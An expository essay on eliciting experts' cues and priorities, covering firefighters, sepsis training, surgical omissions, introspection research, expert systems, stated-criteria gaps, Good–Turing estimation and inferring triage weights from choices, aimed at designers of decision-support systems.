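*Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes the largest set of cues from fire officers, drawn from 15 interviews in Britain and 15 in Nigeria. The researchers chose officers by rank and peer nomination and asked each to describe a difficult fire, in interviews lasting between one and two and a half hours. They identified 134 decision points and 41 different cues. Okoli (2020), in *Expert knowledge elicitation in the firefighting domain*, reports 42 cues from 31 officers but the same number of decision points, so the two papers almost certainly use the same body of interviews.

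The researchers sorted the 41 cues by the kind of information they gave the officer. Cracked walls and gas cylinders indicate danger to the crew. The colour and texture of smoke, the heat and the amount of water already used indicate how serious the fire is. Wind, weather and the distance to a hydrant affect how hard the fire will be to fight. Shouts and panic suggest that someone may be trapped. A senior officer uses the number of fire engines at the scene, or the height of the building, to decide whether to take command or ask for special equipment.

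Some of the officers' explanations are detailed enough to put into a system. A British crew commander with 23 years' service said that if smoke comes out of an opened door and then suddenly starts to suck back in, the fire is short of oxygen and the crew should pull the door shut. Smoke that pulses in and out is another sign of a possible backdraft, an explosion that occurs when air reaches a smouldering fire, and a camera could watch for either sign.

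Many other entries only name something to look at. From "wind direction" or "size of fire", an adviser learns which information to collect but not what to conclude from it. The researchers found that officers had less trouble identifying cues than working out what they implied. Strong wind, for example, spreads the fire and endangers the crew, but with no wind the smoke can thicken until crew members have trouble communicating. A formula that only added points for stronger wind would get one of these cases wrong.

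The officers also disagreed about some cues. One took a crowd shouting for help as a strong sign of a serious incident, while another warned that crowds scream at small fires too. Other cues depend on the local fire service. British officers supplied most of the cues about command, including a rule that a more senior officer takes over when five engines are at the scene. An adviser could use the backdraft signs in any country but would need to learn each service's command rules.

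An interview may accurately record an expert's mistaken belief. A British crew commander with 27 years' service described judging a burned man's chances by how much of his body was affected, and said "anything above 30%, you are dead". The researchers present this as an example of an expert reading severity, but the rule is wrong because modern burns units save most younger adults with burns of that size. Fire officers hand casualties over and may never learn what happened to them, so they have little opportunity to correct such a belief. If designers copied the rule into a triage adviser, it might classify people who could live as beyond saving.

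Okoli also concludes from the interviews that officers decide intuitively by default and deliberate only when they have to. But in his earlier pilot, which covered six British officers and 19 decision points, the officers made ten decisions by intuition within a minute, two by analysis over more than ten minutes, and seven by combining the two. For five of the 19, no standard solution existed and they had to create one. Okoli and colleagues had asked for incidents that taxed the officers' thinking, which probably raised the share of deliberate and improvised decisions. A record built from memorable incidents will overrepresent such decisions, so the designers should not assume its proportions match ordinary work.

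The most useful result of studying experts' work is sometimes a decision not to build a system. Klein and MacGregor gave a sponsor short case studies of how data analysts worked. The sponsor had been considering an expert system, a program meant to reproduce specialists' reasoning. After reading the case studies, the sponsor understood the job better and dropped the project.

### Infections in infants and children

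According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter identified the neonatal nurses' unpublished signs of infection by interviewing 22 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience. Militello adds that a separate group of nurses judged the findings to be accurate, useful and specific, so the cues are unlikely to be habits peculiar to one ward. However, nurses trained in similar places could share a mistaken belief, so their approval is weaker evidence than a comparison with the infants' test results.

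A later project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital went further by turning interviews into training on sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and is easy to miss early on. The team interviewed six experienced physicians, four senior trainees and four interns about patients who had or might have had sepsis, and collected 23 incidents. At least two analysts separately extracted the cues from each incident, then agreed on a list. One cue was capillary refill, the time skin takes to regain its colour after being pressed. Physicians checked it in several ways, so the team recorded the variations rather than a single rule.

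The interviews changed the training. Existing simulations usually began with the patient already very ill, but in many of the reported cases the child declined slowly, so the team wrote scenarios that started earlier. They wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice because cold limbs are a sign of poor circulation. They used a voice changer so that an instructor could answer as a toddler or a schoolchild, and they showed videos of skin that trainees had to interpret. One of the six scenarios looked like simple fluid loss until further signs pointed to sepsis. Another involved a heart rhythm disorder that resembles sepsis, to discourage trainees from diagnosing sepsis every time.

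Before the training began, 18 physicians tried the scenarios and recognised sepsis in 19 of 54 simulated cases (35 per cent). The experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times those of novices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the experts may have had no advantage. Militello treats the result as evidence that experienced physicians were more likely to recognise sepsis, which claims too much for so small a sample. Physicians who scored higher for handling a case overall were clearly more likely to have recognised the sepsis (odds ratio 4.1, interval 1.7 to 10.0), partly because it is hard to manage sepsis well without noticing it.

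The hospital still runs the scenarios in 45 two-hour sessions a year. Its teaching staff say that residents have become better at recognising sepsis, and that a series of missed cases occurred in units that trained residents did not cover. Militello calls this a natural experiment, though she concedes that nobody can be certain. The comparison proves little without counts of missed cases in both kinds of unit, and the units without trained residents also had different staff and patients. She also writes that the training improved patient outcomes, based on the staff's impression.

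Evidence from training in general is stronger. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon of 20 studies of training based on cognitive task analysis, which found a large average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations. This suggests that people can learn from the material these interviews produce. It doesn't show whether an AI can learn as much from the same material, because trainees use their senses and earlier experience to fill gaps in the text. For example, a physician who has felt many children's feet can recognize "cold extremities", but a program would need a temperature reading or a person to feel the foot and report.

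### What the tests of the method show

Researchers have tested how reliable these interviews are. According to Militello, researchers in a 1987 study interviewed people again three and five months later and found that they described their incidents in the same way. Other studies found that analysts who separately coded the same interviews agreed with each other. Not every team has measured this agreement. For *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, two co-authors reviewed samples of the coding and then all three authors settled on the categories together, which resolved disagreements without measuring how many there were.

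*Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (Militello and Hutton, 1998) presented the shorter interviews as a toolkit for practitioners, since earlier methods took too many resources for most designers. Militello tested whether beginners could use them. Psychology graduate students new to the subject attended a six-hour workshop, after which 12 interviewed civilian firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. The students then turned what they learned into training materials. Specialists in the two jobs and cognitive psychologists rated the materials without knowing each student's interview group, and judged that the students had collected accurate, relevant information about thinking, not only about actions.

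This is encouraging for a fire service that cannot hire psychologists. But raters can spot a false or trivial statement more easily than an omission, so the students could have earned high ratings and still missed the most important cues.

None of these checks shows that an expert used the cue he reported. A consistent account months later may mean only that he has settled on a story. Klein and MacGregor say that officers remember critical incidents well partly because they have since thought about and discussed them, but those discussions could also supply reasons the officers did not have at the time. Agreement between analysts shows that the transcript is clear, and approval by colleagues shows that the explanation is plausible to people in the same trade. The officer on HMS Gloucester, who was sure he had felt a missile accelerate when it had not, could have passed all of these tests.

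An expert's explanation of a decision can be wrong and still identify a useful cue. If cold feet predict sepsis, a system should check for them, even if the physician who mentioned them was actually responding to the child's expression. Designers can use records to test whether a cue predicts the outcome, without knowing what the physician relied on. But if the physician relied on the child's expression and nobody mentioned it, the system will lack the better cue, and testing the reported one won't reveal the omission.

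Simulations can test whether experts use a cue. The designers could randomly assign officers to a version of a scenario with the cue or a version without it. If officers withdraw from the basement fire as often when the recording is loud as when it is quiet, the quiet is probably not what prompts them to withdraw. The Cincinnati team could have run a similar test by leaving the ice off half of its mannequins. Such experiments need more participants than most interview studies have, but larger studies are feasible. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues report on interviews with 102 anaesthetists who had each worked through simulated emergencies.

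### Giving the work to a language model

One practical difficulty in that study was getting interviewers at many sites to use the same technique. Analysis is also slow. The study of emergency commanders that used the Hollywood question produced more than 51 hours of recordings from 31 people. Designers will be tempted to use a language model for both interviewing and analysis, because it could give every officer the same questions and draft a list of cues from a transcript in minutes.

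A model analysing an interview has been trained on a great deal of writing about fires, so it may add a textbook cue that the officer never mentioned, or turn an odd remark into a familiar one. The odd remarks matter most, because the model is least likely to predict a cue that is missing from the literature. For example, it could easily write that the captain "noticed high temperature" and leave out that he felt the heat through the open ear flaps of his mask. The designers should require the officer's exact words beside every cue, and have a person read the whole transcript for anything the model missed.

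Interviewing is harder to hand over to a model. Brown and colleagues advise interviewers to learn the language of the trade until they are almost experts, and a model may do that well. It may be worse at noticing that an officer has paused, or that his hands are showing the slope of a roof while he talks about something else. It could also suggest a cue the officer hasn't mentioned, for example by asking whether the room was quiet when he has said nothing about sound. A human interviewer can make the same mistake, but a model used across a whole fire service would repeat it with every officer, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

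A fair trial would randomly assign officers to a human or a model interviewer, then have both human analysts and a model code all the transcripts. The researchers should count how many cues each analyst finds, how many of those the transcript does not support, and how many are missing from the training manuals. Few cues will be missing from the manuals, so a single score for overall agreement would hide them.

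### A cue table for the basement fire

Interview notes become usable when someone matches each cue with its meaning and the action that follows from it. The table below illustrates this with the basement fire. The cues and the order to leave come from Klein's account, but the other actions and the novice errors are plausible inventions that an interviewer would have to check with officers.

| Cue | Meaning | Expectation broken | Action | Likely novice error |
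|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flames roar back after two attacks with the hose | The water is not reaching the main fire | A kitchen fire weakens under water | Stop, step back and consider where else the fire could be | Spray for longer or ask for a bigger hose |
| Living room is very hot | There is more fire than the crew can see | A small kitchen fire leaves the next room cooler | Suspect fire below or inside the walls | Assume all the heat comes from the kitchen |
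| Little noise for so much heat | Something, perhaps the floor, is muffling the fire | A fire this hot is loud | Treat the floor as unsafe | Take the quiet as a sign that the fire is dying |
| Several signs fail to fit a kitchen fire | The first reading of the fire is wrong | The fire behaves like others of its type | Order everyone out, then look for the cause | Wait for an explanation before leaving |

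The lieutenant could not have filled in the second column that night. The last row comes closest to what he knew, and it is the hardest to turn into a rule because it depends on knowing how an ordinary kitchen fire behaves.

The table lacks thresholds, such as how hot is too hot, and it does not show how often each cue is a false alarm. The method of choosing incidents makes the second gap worse. Interviewers ask for memorable fires, so they hear about the hot room above a hidden fire and not about the hot rooms where nothing happened. They learn how often the cue appears when there is danger, while an adviser needs to know how likely danger is when the cue appears. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

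P(H | c) = P(c | H) × P(H) / [P(c | H) × P(H) + P(c | not H) × P(not H)]

Here H means a hidden fire under the floor and c is the cue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 house fire in 200 has a hidden fire, that the living room is unusually hot in 80 per cent of those, and that it is unusually hot in 5 per cent of the rest. The chance of a hidden fire given a hot room is then only about 7 per cent. If the stubborn flames and the quiet had the same frequencies, and the three cues were otherwise unrelated, all three together would raise the chance to about 95 per cent. In a real fire the cues would overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But the example shows why an officer might ignore each cue on its own and still be right to leave when he notices all three.

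To replace the invented numbers, the designers need data from ordinary fires as well as memorable ones. They could ask officers about times when they withdrew a crew and the floor turned out to be sound, and collect temperature and sound readings from routine house fires. Even good numbers would not determine when to leave. If the chance of a hidden fire is 7 per cent, withdrawing makes sense only if staying above a hidden fire is more than about 12 times as bad as leaving a safe house too early. An interview about a past fire can show that the lieutenant left, but not what ratio he would have accepted.

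## What experts leave out, and how to estimate it

The cue table for the basement fire contains only what the lieutenant eventually told an interviewer. Designers who build an adviser from such tables need to know roughly how much is missing, and why. If nobody asked about a cue, another question may reveal it. If an officer no longer notices that he uses the cue, the designers may have to watch him work. If he made up his explanation after the event, more questions will only produce more made-up explanations.

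### Steps that nobody asked about

The best counts of omissions come from surgery. Surgical training relies heavily on experts describing procedures completely, as Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching junior residents to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and they were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards an interviewer questioned them in detail about the procedure and turned their answers into a list of 26 steps and 16 decision points. On film, the surgeons had described 43, 38 and 25 per cent of the decision points.

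These figures depend on how the researchers made the list. It came from the same three surgeons, so it includes only items that at least one of them could state when asked. A decision that only one surgeon makes still counts as an omission by the other two. A single analyst did all the interviewing and scoring, so nobody knows whether another would have produced the same list.

Cricothyrotomy is a rare emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a better test with this procedure, because the researchers also interviewed three surgeons who had not taught on film and compiled a reference list of 46 steps. While teaching, the three filmed experts left out an average of 10 of the 14 facts a trainee needs, 14 of the 27 actions, and 3.6 of the 5 decisions.

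The same study also gives a rough idea of how many omissions an interviewer can recover. When asked to describe the operation, the experts gave an average of 20 of the 46 steps. Structured questions raised the average to 31, recovering about two-fifths of the steps they had first left out. The other 15 steps are not necessarily impossible to put into words, since one surgeon may do without a step that another considers essential.

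Each study had three experts, so the percentages could easily differ elsewhere. But these were good teachers who were trying to be complete, and they still left out most of the decisions. A fire service that asks its best captain to write down how he reads a building should expect similar omissions. Recovering the missing steps seems worth the effort. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* mentions that hip replacement training based on such interviews led to shorter operations with fewer errors.

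### Skills that have become automatic

Sullivan and colleagues think their surgeons left things out because the skill had become automatic. With enough practice, people perform a task with little attention and no longer have its separate steps in mind. Sullivan and colleagues even write that experts have "literally lost access" to their decisions. The study's results do not fit this claim well, since the same surgeons supplied the missing decisions when an interviewer asked. Perhaps the surgeons were working out what they must have done, which anyone can do after performing a task they know.

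*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) describes a 1966 experiment by Dean and Martin that isolates the effect of practice. People learned pairs of items that they could link through lists they had learned earlier. Most said afterwards that they had used at least one such link, but a group that practised for ten more trials after learning the pairs reported using the links less often. Commanding a fire is very different from memorising pairs, but a commander with twenty years' service has had far more practice than ten extra trials, and may likewise report fewer of the intermediate steps in a decision.

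Ericsson and Simon's explanation is that people can report little beyond what they are paying attention to or have just paid attention to. The designers should therefore ask officers to think aloud in a simulator, or question them as soon as an exercise ends, as well as interviewing them about old fires. People under heavy mental load tend to say less or stop talking, so recordings of officers thinking aloud will probably capture the least at the hardest moments. Officers with only a few years in command may be able to describe steps that veterans no longer notice, but the designers would have to check with the veterans that those steps are sound.

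### Perception and movement

Some knowledge is hard to state even when experts are aware of using it. The surgeons were better at saying what to do than how to do it. In the colonoscopy study, they named between 46 and 61 per cent of the steps but explained how to perform only 26 to 50 per cent. In the cricothyrotomy study, they explained how to perform 13 per cent of the actions. One colonoscopy step is to judge how much one can push without causing harm. A surgeon can mention that decision in a sentence, but a resident who hears it still won't know how much pushing is too much.

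Putting a perception into words may also damage it. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber's face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who had done an unrelated task. Alogna and colleagues repeated the experiment in more than 20 laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report* (2014) and found a smaller effect that depended on timing. Writing the description straight after the video lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, while writing it 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, lowered them by 16.

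These experiments used faces rather than fires, and none of the participants were experts. The result still suggests an easy precaution for the designers, which is to have officers judge the recorded fires before describing their cues. An officer who spends an hour describing smoke and then judges smoke on video may score below his real skill.

### Standards that belong to a community

An expert may also be unable to state a standard because no single person holds it. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Adding rules did not reduce the disagreement, but having the inspectors review each other's work did, because comparing cases let them settle together what the code had left open.

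Spangher and colleagues' own data on Reddit moderators suggest that part of such a standard can be stated if the interviewer deals with one community at a time. They tested how well written criteria could predict which posts the moderators of four communities, mostly about books and stories, would remove. They measured how often a model ranked a removed post above one that stayed up, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The criteria scored 61 per cent with the same weights for all four communities, and between about 70 and 84 per cent when each community had its own weights. The moderators' standards had looked hard to state partly because the communities disagreed about which criteria mattered. In eight other tasks, however, fitting each subfield separately made little difference.

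Designers should try to define "acceptable damage" and "some risk" separately for each fire service before concluding that the terms cannot be defined. They could give officers from one service the same twenty cases, have them compare answers, and write down what the officers say when they disagree.

### Reasons made up afterwards

A false explanation can be harder to notice than an omission because it leaves no gap. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the best-known paper on the subject, Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

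In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned position, and when an interviewer suggested it, virtually all denied it. In another, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the hints raised the frequency of such answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the word pairs, but explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

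People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, and left a passage describing a baby's dirty crib out of some copies. The passage made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had made the scene more moving. An interviewer who turned those answers into a rubric would give points for a detail that had no measurable effect.

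In the study closest to emergency work, Latané and Darley found that people who overhear what sounds like a seizure are less likely to help when more people can hear it. The researchers asked their subjects in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the subjects kept saying it had not.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, which would exaggerate how often people are wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. A later critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to hints in the experiments about what was expected of them. It also objects that they took similar answers from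 participants and outside observers as a sign that the participants had no special insight. This objection seems fair, because a participant who remembers and an observer who guesses well can give the same answer.

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the false reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to. A shopper who paid no attention to position has no memory of it, so she has to infer a reason. Reports are much better when the question is specific, concerns something the person attended to, and comes soon afterwards. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". They also describe a boy who had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked him how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said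 he did not know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the patterns.

Both sides would worry about an interviewer who keeps asking an officer why he withdrew. The officer will probably mention heat and smoke, because firefighters learn that these are reasons to withdraw, whether or not they influenced him that day. It is safer to ask what he saw, heard and felt at that moment, and the interviewer should accept "I don't know" as an answer. The critical decision method helps here because it keeps to one real incident, but its timing is poor, since the incident may be months or years old.

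It is hard to tell whether the lieutenant's account of the basement fire is a memory or something he worked out later. The quiet is an unusual detail, which supports his account, because a man inventing a reason would more likely pick a familiar one. But by the time of the interview he knew the fire had been under the floor, and anyone who knows that can see why the room would be quiet.

### What happened to expert systems

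Programmers ran into these problems on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems from if-then rules obtained from specialists. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (Leu and Abbass, 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which an interviewer draws out what the expert knows, sorts it, and converts it into a form a computer can run. The interviewing was slow, and builders came to call it the bottleneck in making these systems.

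The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, that experts, unlike beginners, do not follow rules. An expert sees a situation as similar to earlier ones and responds. If an interviewer insists on rules, the expert goes back to the ones he learned as a beginner, and the program built from them performs like a competent beginner.

The builders answered that experts did not have to state everything in advance. MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, could show which rules had led to its advice, so a physician who disagreed could trace the advice back to a rule and add the missing condition. This relies on experts' ability to recognise a wrong answer even when they cannot explain their reasoning. In a blind test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions for ten meningitis cases acceptable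 65 per cent of the time. They also rated prescriptions by five Stanford faculty members, none of whom scored above 62.5 per cent.

Rules can match experts at choosing antibiotics, so Dreyfus was wrong to think they never could. His objection holds up better for perception. MYCIN did not examine patients, so a doctor had to notice what was relevant and type it in. Correcting the rules case by case also requires many cases and someone who can tell when an answer is wrong. That is feasible for meningitis prescriptions, but much less so for judging whether a floor will collapse.

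### How much stated criteria miss

In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues published the first large-scale measurement of how much of a judgment stated criteria fail to capture. They used decisions that people had already made for their own purposes, collecting 317 million votes, verdicts and selections on 2.8 million texts. They set up 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, such as predicting whether a conference accepts a paper, programmers adopt a proposed code change, readers upvote a story, or a government agency responds to a comment on a proposed rule.

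For each task, they compared three models, each using more information than the one before. The first uses only the results of programs, such as whether code passes its tests. The second also uses a language model's scores on written criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The third, called the full model, is a language model trained on the texts and the decisions. The articulability gap is the difference in accuracy between the second and third models.

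For stories posted on a Reddit writing forum, the programs ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 60.9 per cent of the time. Written criteria raised this to 66.5 per cent and the full model reached 79.2. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the full model gained 29.2 points and the criteria 16.5. The share that the criteria missed is therefore

1 − (66.5 − 50) / (79.2 − 50) = 0.43

or 43 per cent of what was predictable. Only 28 of the tasks have the results needed for this calculation. The field averages below cover 19 of them.

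| Field | Tasks | Average share missed by stated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 3 | 39.2% |
| Fiction | 2 | 38.6% |
| Humour | 3 | 15.3% |
| Software | 4 | 13.9% |
| Comments on proposed rules | 2 | 13.5% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 12.1% |
| Press releases | 1 | 10.9% |

Humour surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be among the hardest to put into words. The share that criteria missed also varied within fields. In software, criteria missed 28 per cent of what decides whether programmers adopt a change to a shared project, but only about 8 to 12 per cent of what makes a good answer to a stated question. Across all the fields, they missed about 30 per cent when people judged a whole work and 13 per cent when people judged an answer to a problem. The gap also tended to be smaller when judges get quick, clear feedback. Both patterns came from sorting the tasks after the gaps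 were known, so they are only suggestive. An order on the fireground is more like an answer to a problem than like a short story, but nobody has tested whether the first pattern holds for such orders.

Spangher and colleagues report that the gap grows with the number of people involved in a judgment, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks, and they link this to Collins's collective tacit knowledge. Their appendix weakens the finding, because the number of judges mostly depends on the type of decision. One person accepts an answer, a few reviewers judge a paper, and a crowd votes on a joke. For crowd votes, the model even has to predict the number of people who voted for a text. The safer conclusion is that crowds' preferences were the hardest to state as criteria and expert selections were the easiest.

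One task, predicting how often other researchers would cite a paper, hints at what the criteria lacked. A simple comparison with the most similar papers scored 74 per cent, while all the stated criteria together scored 63. Adding that comparison to the criteria model closed nearly half the gap. Someone who has read the rest of the field can tell what is new in a paper, much as the lieutenant could tell that a kitchen fire was behaving oddly because he knew many ordinary ones. But the same kind of comparison did not help with jokes, so it does not explain the gap in general.

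#### Is the gap real?

Spangher and colleagues tested whether better criteria would close the gap between the full model and the stated criteria. They generated criteria until further rounds added little, improved the wording, and tried stronger judges and other ways of combining the scores, but the gap remained. They also looked for features that predict a decision without being a reason for it, such as the time of day when someone posted a joke. Here the evidence for the gap is weaker. In 13 tasks, they removed from the full model's predictions everything such features could account for, and the model then beat the stated criteria in only three. They consider this correction too severe because it also removes real quality (a longer story may be better because it is longer). That is reasonable, but the size of the gap in the other ten tasks remains uncertain.

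A more important limit for anyone who interviews experts is that no expert wrote criteria for the study. Language models proposed them, or the researchers took them from existing online guidance and rules. A critical decision interview with an experienced editor might have revealed what they missed. The gap therefore measures what this method of writing criteria left out, and a better method might narrow it.

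The gap matters when the two models disagree about real choices. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model was better than the criteria model at picking the text people had preferred. When the models disagreed about which paper was cited more, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model.

Spangher and colleagues then tested what happens when someone selects new texts by stated criteria. Language models wrote sets of responses to the same prompts, and the full model and the criteria model each ranked them. On average, the full model's top choice was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, but the criteria model's top choice was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Selecting by stated criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than selecting by the full model lost of the stated criteria. In fiction, the criteria model favoured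 escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, ambiguity and voice. However, no people judged these texts, and some of the asymmetry would arise simply because the full model had access to most of what the criteria measured. The researchers also did not train a system on the criteria to see whether its writing got worse.

All seven fields are creative in the researchers' sense, meaning that people in the field decide what counts as good. All the material is text, and none of it concerns emergencies. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they say they have not shown that it is tacit knowledge as a person holds it, and they chose the word "gap" to avoid claiming more. So it would be a mistake to tell a fire service that criteria will miss 14 or 39 per cent of its officers' judgment.

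The method could still be useful to a fire service that had recordings and several thousand judged cases. With only written scenarios, neither model would have information about the heat and noise, so the measured gap between them could be small even though the most important information was missing.

### Estimating what is still to come

A fire service cannot measure an articulability gap from thirty interviews, but it can estimate whether more would be worthwhile. Interviewers usually stop at saturation, the point when they feel they are hearing nothing new. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* gives the usual number of experts as more than 15, with saturation as the guide. Sullivan and colleagues used three experts because studies in other fields had found that two to five were enough.

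The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next sighting will be of something new. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. In its original form, it divides the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. Spangher and colleagues apply a simpler version to criteria by calculating the share of proposals in the latest round that nobody had made before.

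Suppose the designers record every mention of a cue, and 6 of the last 40 mentions are of cues that no earlier officer had given:

μ = 6 / 40 = 0.15

About 15 per cent of further mentions would then be new, so another 40 mentions should add at most six cues, and probably fewer as the list fills. Because the estimate rests on only 40 mentions, its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 7 to 29 per cent. The true uncertainty is greater because one talkative officer may supply several of the new cues.

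The 15 per cent refers to mentions. It doesn't mean that the list contains 85 per cent of all the cues, because there could be dozens of others that officers mention very rarely. It also treats every cue as equally important. Spangher and colleagues deal with importance by asking how much the latest round of criteria improved prediction. If the gain was G, they put the value of everything still to be found at no more than

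G × μ / (1 − μ)

This is the total if each further round adds a fraction μ of the previous round's gain. If the last round of interviews had improved predictions by 2 percentage points, all future interviews together would add about 0.35 points. The calculation assumes that useful criteria are usually found early, so the researchers make a separate allowance for a rare, valuable one found late. They tested the limit by stopping their searches early at 30 different points, and what they found next stayed within it each time.

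It might not hold for fires. Officers probably mention the obvious cues first, and those are not always the ones that save a crew. A quiet room is easy to overlook, and only one officer in fifty may ever have had reason to notice it.

If elicitation stops too soon, ordinary omissions can look like tacit knowledge. One of Spangher and colleagues' tasks was to predict which jokes the staff of a television show would pick. The first set of written criteria scored 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. Further rounds raised the score to 70, close to the full model's 73, so most of the initial gap came from criteria that could be written down but had been left out.

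A low Good–Turing estimate does not prove that the list is complete, because it covers only what these officers could still say in answer to these questions. If a cue is automatic, or nobody has a word for it, no officer mentions it, and it affects neither the 6 nor the 40. The estimate can therefore fall to zero even when the list is missing the cue that officers rely on most.

Changing the method can reveal some of these cues. If interviews have stopped producing new ones, the designers could have officers work through recorded fires, pausing the recordings to ask what they notice. A sudden rise in new cues would show that the officers knew more than the interviews had drawn out. To detect cues that the officers still don't mention, the designers have to look at their decisions. If two recorded fires match on every cue in the list, but officers who judge them separately keep withdrawing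 from one and staying in the other, they are responding to something missing from the list.

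## Inferring priorities from experts' choices in triage

An officer's decision to withdraw a crew reveals something about his priorities even if he cannot explain it. Suppose the designers show him descriptions of fires that differ only in the stated chance of a hidden fire under the floor. He withdraws the crew about half the time when the chance is 10 per cent, usually keeps it inside when the chance is lower, and usually withdraws it when the chance is higher. At 10 per cent, he is about equally willing to stay or leave, although leaving is nine times as likely to be the mistake (0.9 / 0.1 = 9). The designers can therefore infer, without asking him for a ratio, that he treats staying above a hidden fire as about nine times as bad as leaving a safe house. If his turning point were 20 per cent, the ratio would be about four.

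A simple choice experiment suits triage well because a medic alone with two casualties has to treat one of them first. The US military's In the Moment programme has used medics' choices in such experiments to set an AI's priorities.

### From choices to weights

The usual way to analyse such choices is the logistic choice model. It gives each option a score U, which adds up the option's features multiplied by how much the person cares about each. The chance that he picks option A over option B depends on the difference between the scores:

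P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

If the scores are equal, he picks each with probability 0.5. As the gap widens, the probability that he picks the one with the higher score approaches 1 without reaching it, which allows for lapses and for considerations that the description leaves out.

Suppose a medic has two plans. Under plan A, 2.4 casualties survive on average. Under plan B only 1.6 do, but he treats the worst injured person first. If he gives a weight of 2 to each expected survivor and 1 to treating the worst injured, then

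U_A = 2 × 2.4 = 4.8

U_B = 2 × 1.6 + 1 = 4.2

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.65

The designers have to work backwards from the choices to the weights that would have made those choices most probable. Repeating a single question is not enough. If the medic picks plan A 65 per cent of the time, they learn only that 0.8a − b = 0.6, where a is his weight for a survivor and b is his weight for treating the worst injured. They need a second question, in which plan A saves only 0.4 more people. If he now picks A 45 per cent of the time, then 0.4a − b = −0.2, and the two equations give a = 2 and b = 1.

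The objective depends on the ratio b/a. Here it is 0.5, so this medic would give up half an expected survivor to treat the worst injured person first. The size of the weights shows how consistently he chooses. If both were twice as large, the ratio would be the same, but he would pick plan A 77 per cent of the time instead of 65. The designers should therefore compare medics by their ratios. An AI that always takes the option with the higher score removes the medic's inconsistency but keeps his systematic errors, as bootstrapping does.

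### What the choices leave open

The calculation worked because the two questions offered different numbers of extra survivors for the same sacrifice. If every question had offered exactly 0.8 extra survivors for not treating the worst injured, medics with very different priorities would have given the same answers, as these three do.

| Weight per survivor | Weight for treating the worst injured | Picks plan A | Treats the worst injured first when survivors are equal |
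|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 65% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 65% | 97% |

The first medic does not care about severity at all and the third cares a great deal, but the designers could not tell them apart by asking more questions of this kind. The same problem arises whenever two features change in a fixed proportion to each other. This is often nearly the case in records of real incidents, since the worst injured usually have the poorest chance of surviving. In invented cases, the designers can vary each feature independently.

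Choices also can't be used to infer the weight an expert gives to a cue that the case description omits. If neither plan mentions that a casualty has gone pale and clammy, that cue doesn't affect the difference between the plans' scores, so any weight for it fits the answers equally well. The medic may also guess the missing details. If he reads "worst injured" and pictures someone who will die anyway, his low weight for severity partly reflects that guess.

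The more general problem is that a choice reflects both what a person believes and what he wants. A medic who passes over a casualty may care less about him, or may think he is beyond help. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes a triage task that separates the two. Participants watch a simulated patient whose condition changes, score how much danger the patient is in, and then choose a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a standard urgency scale. If two participants give the same risk score but choose different levels, they disagree about how to respond to the danger. The designers could add a similar question to every scenario with little effort.

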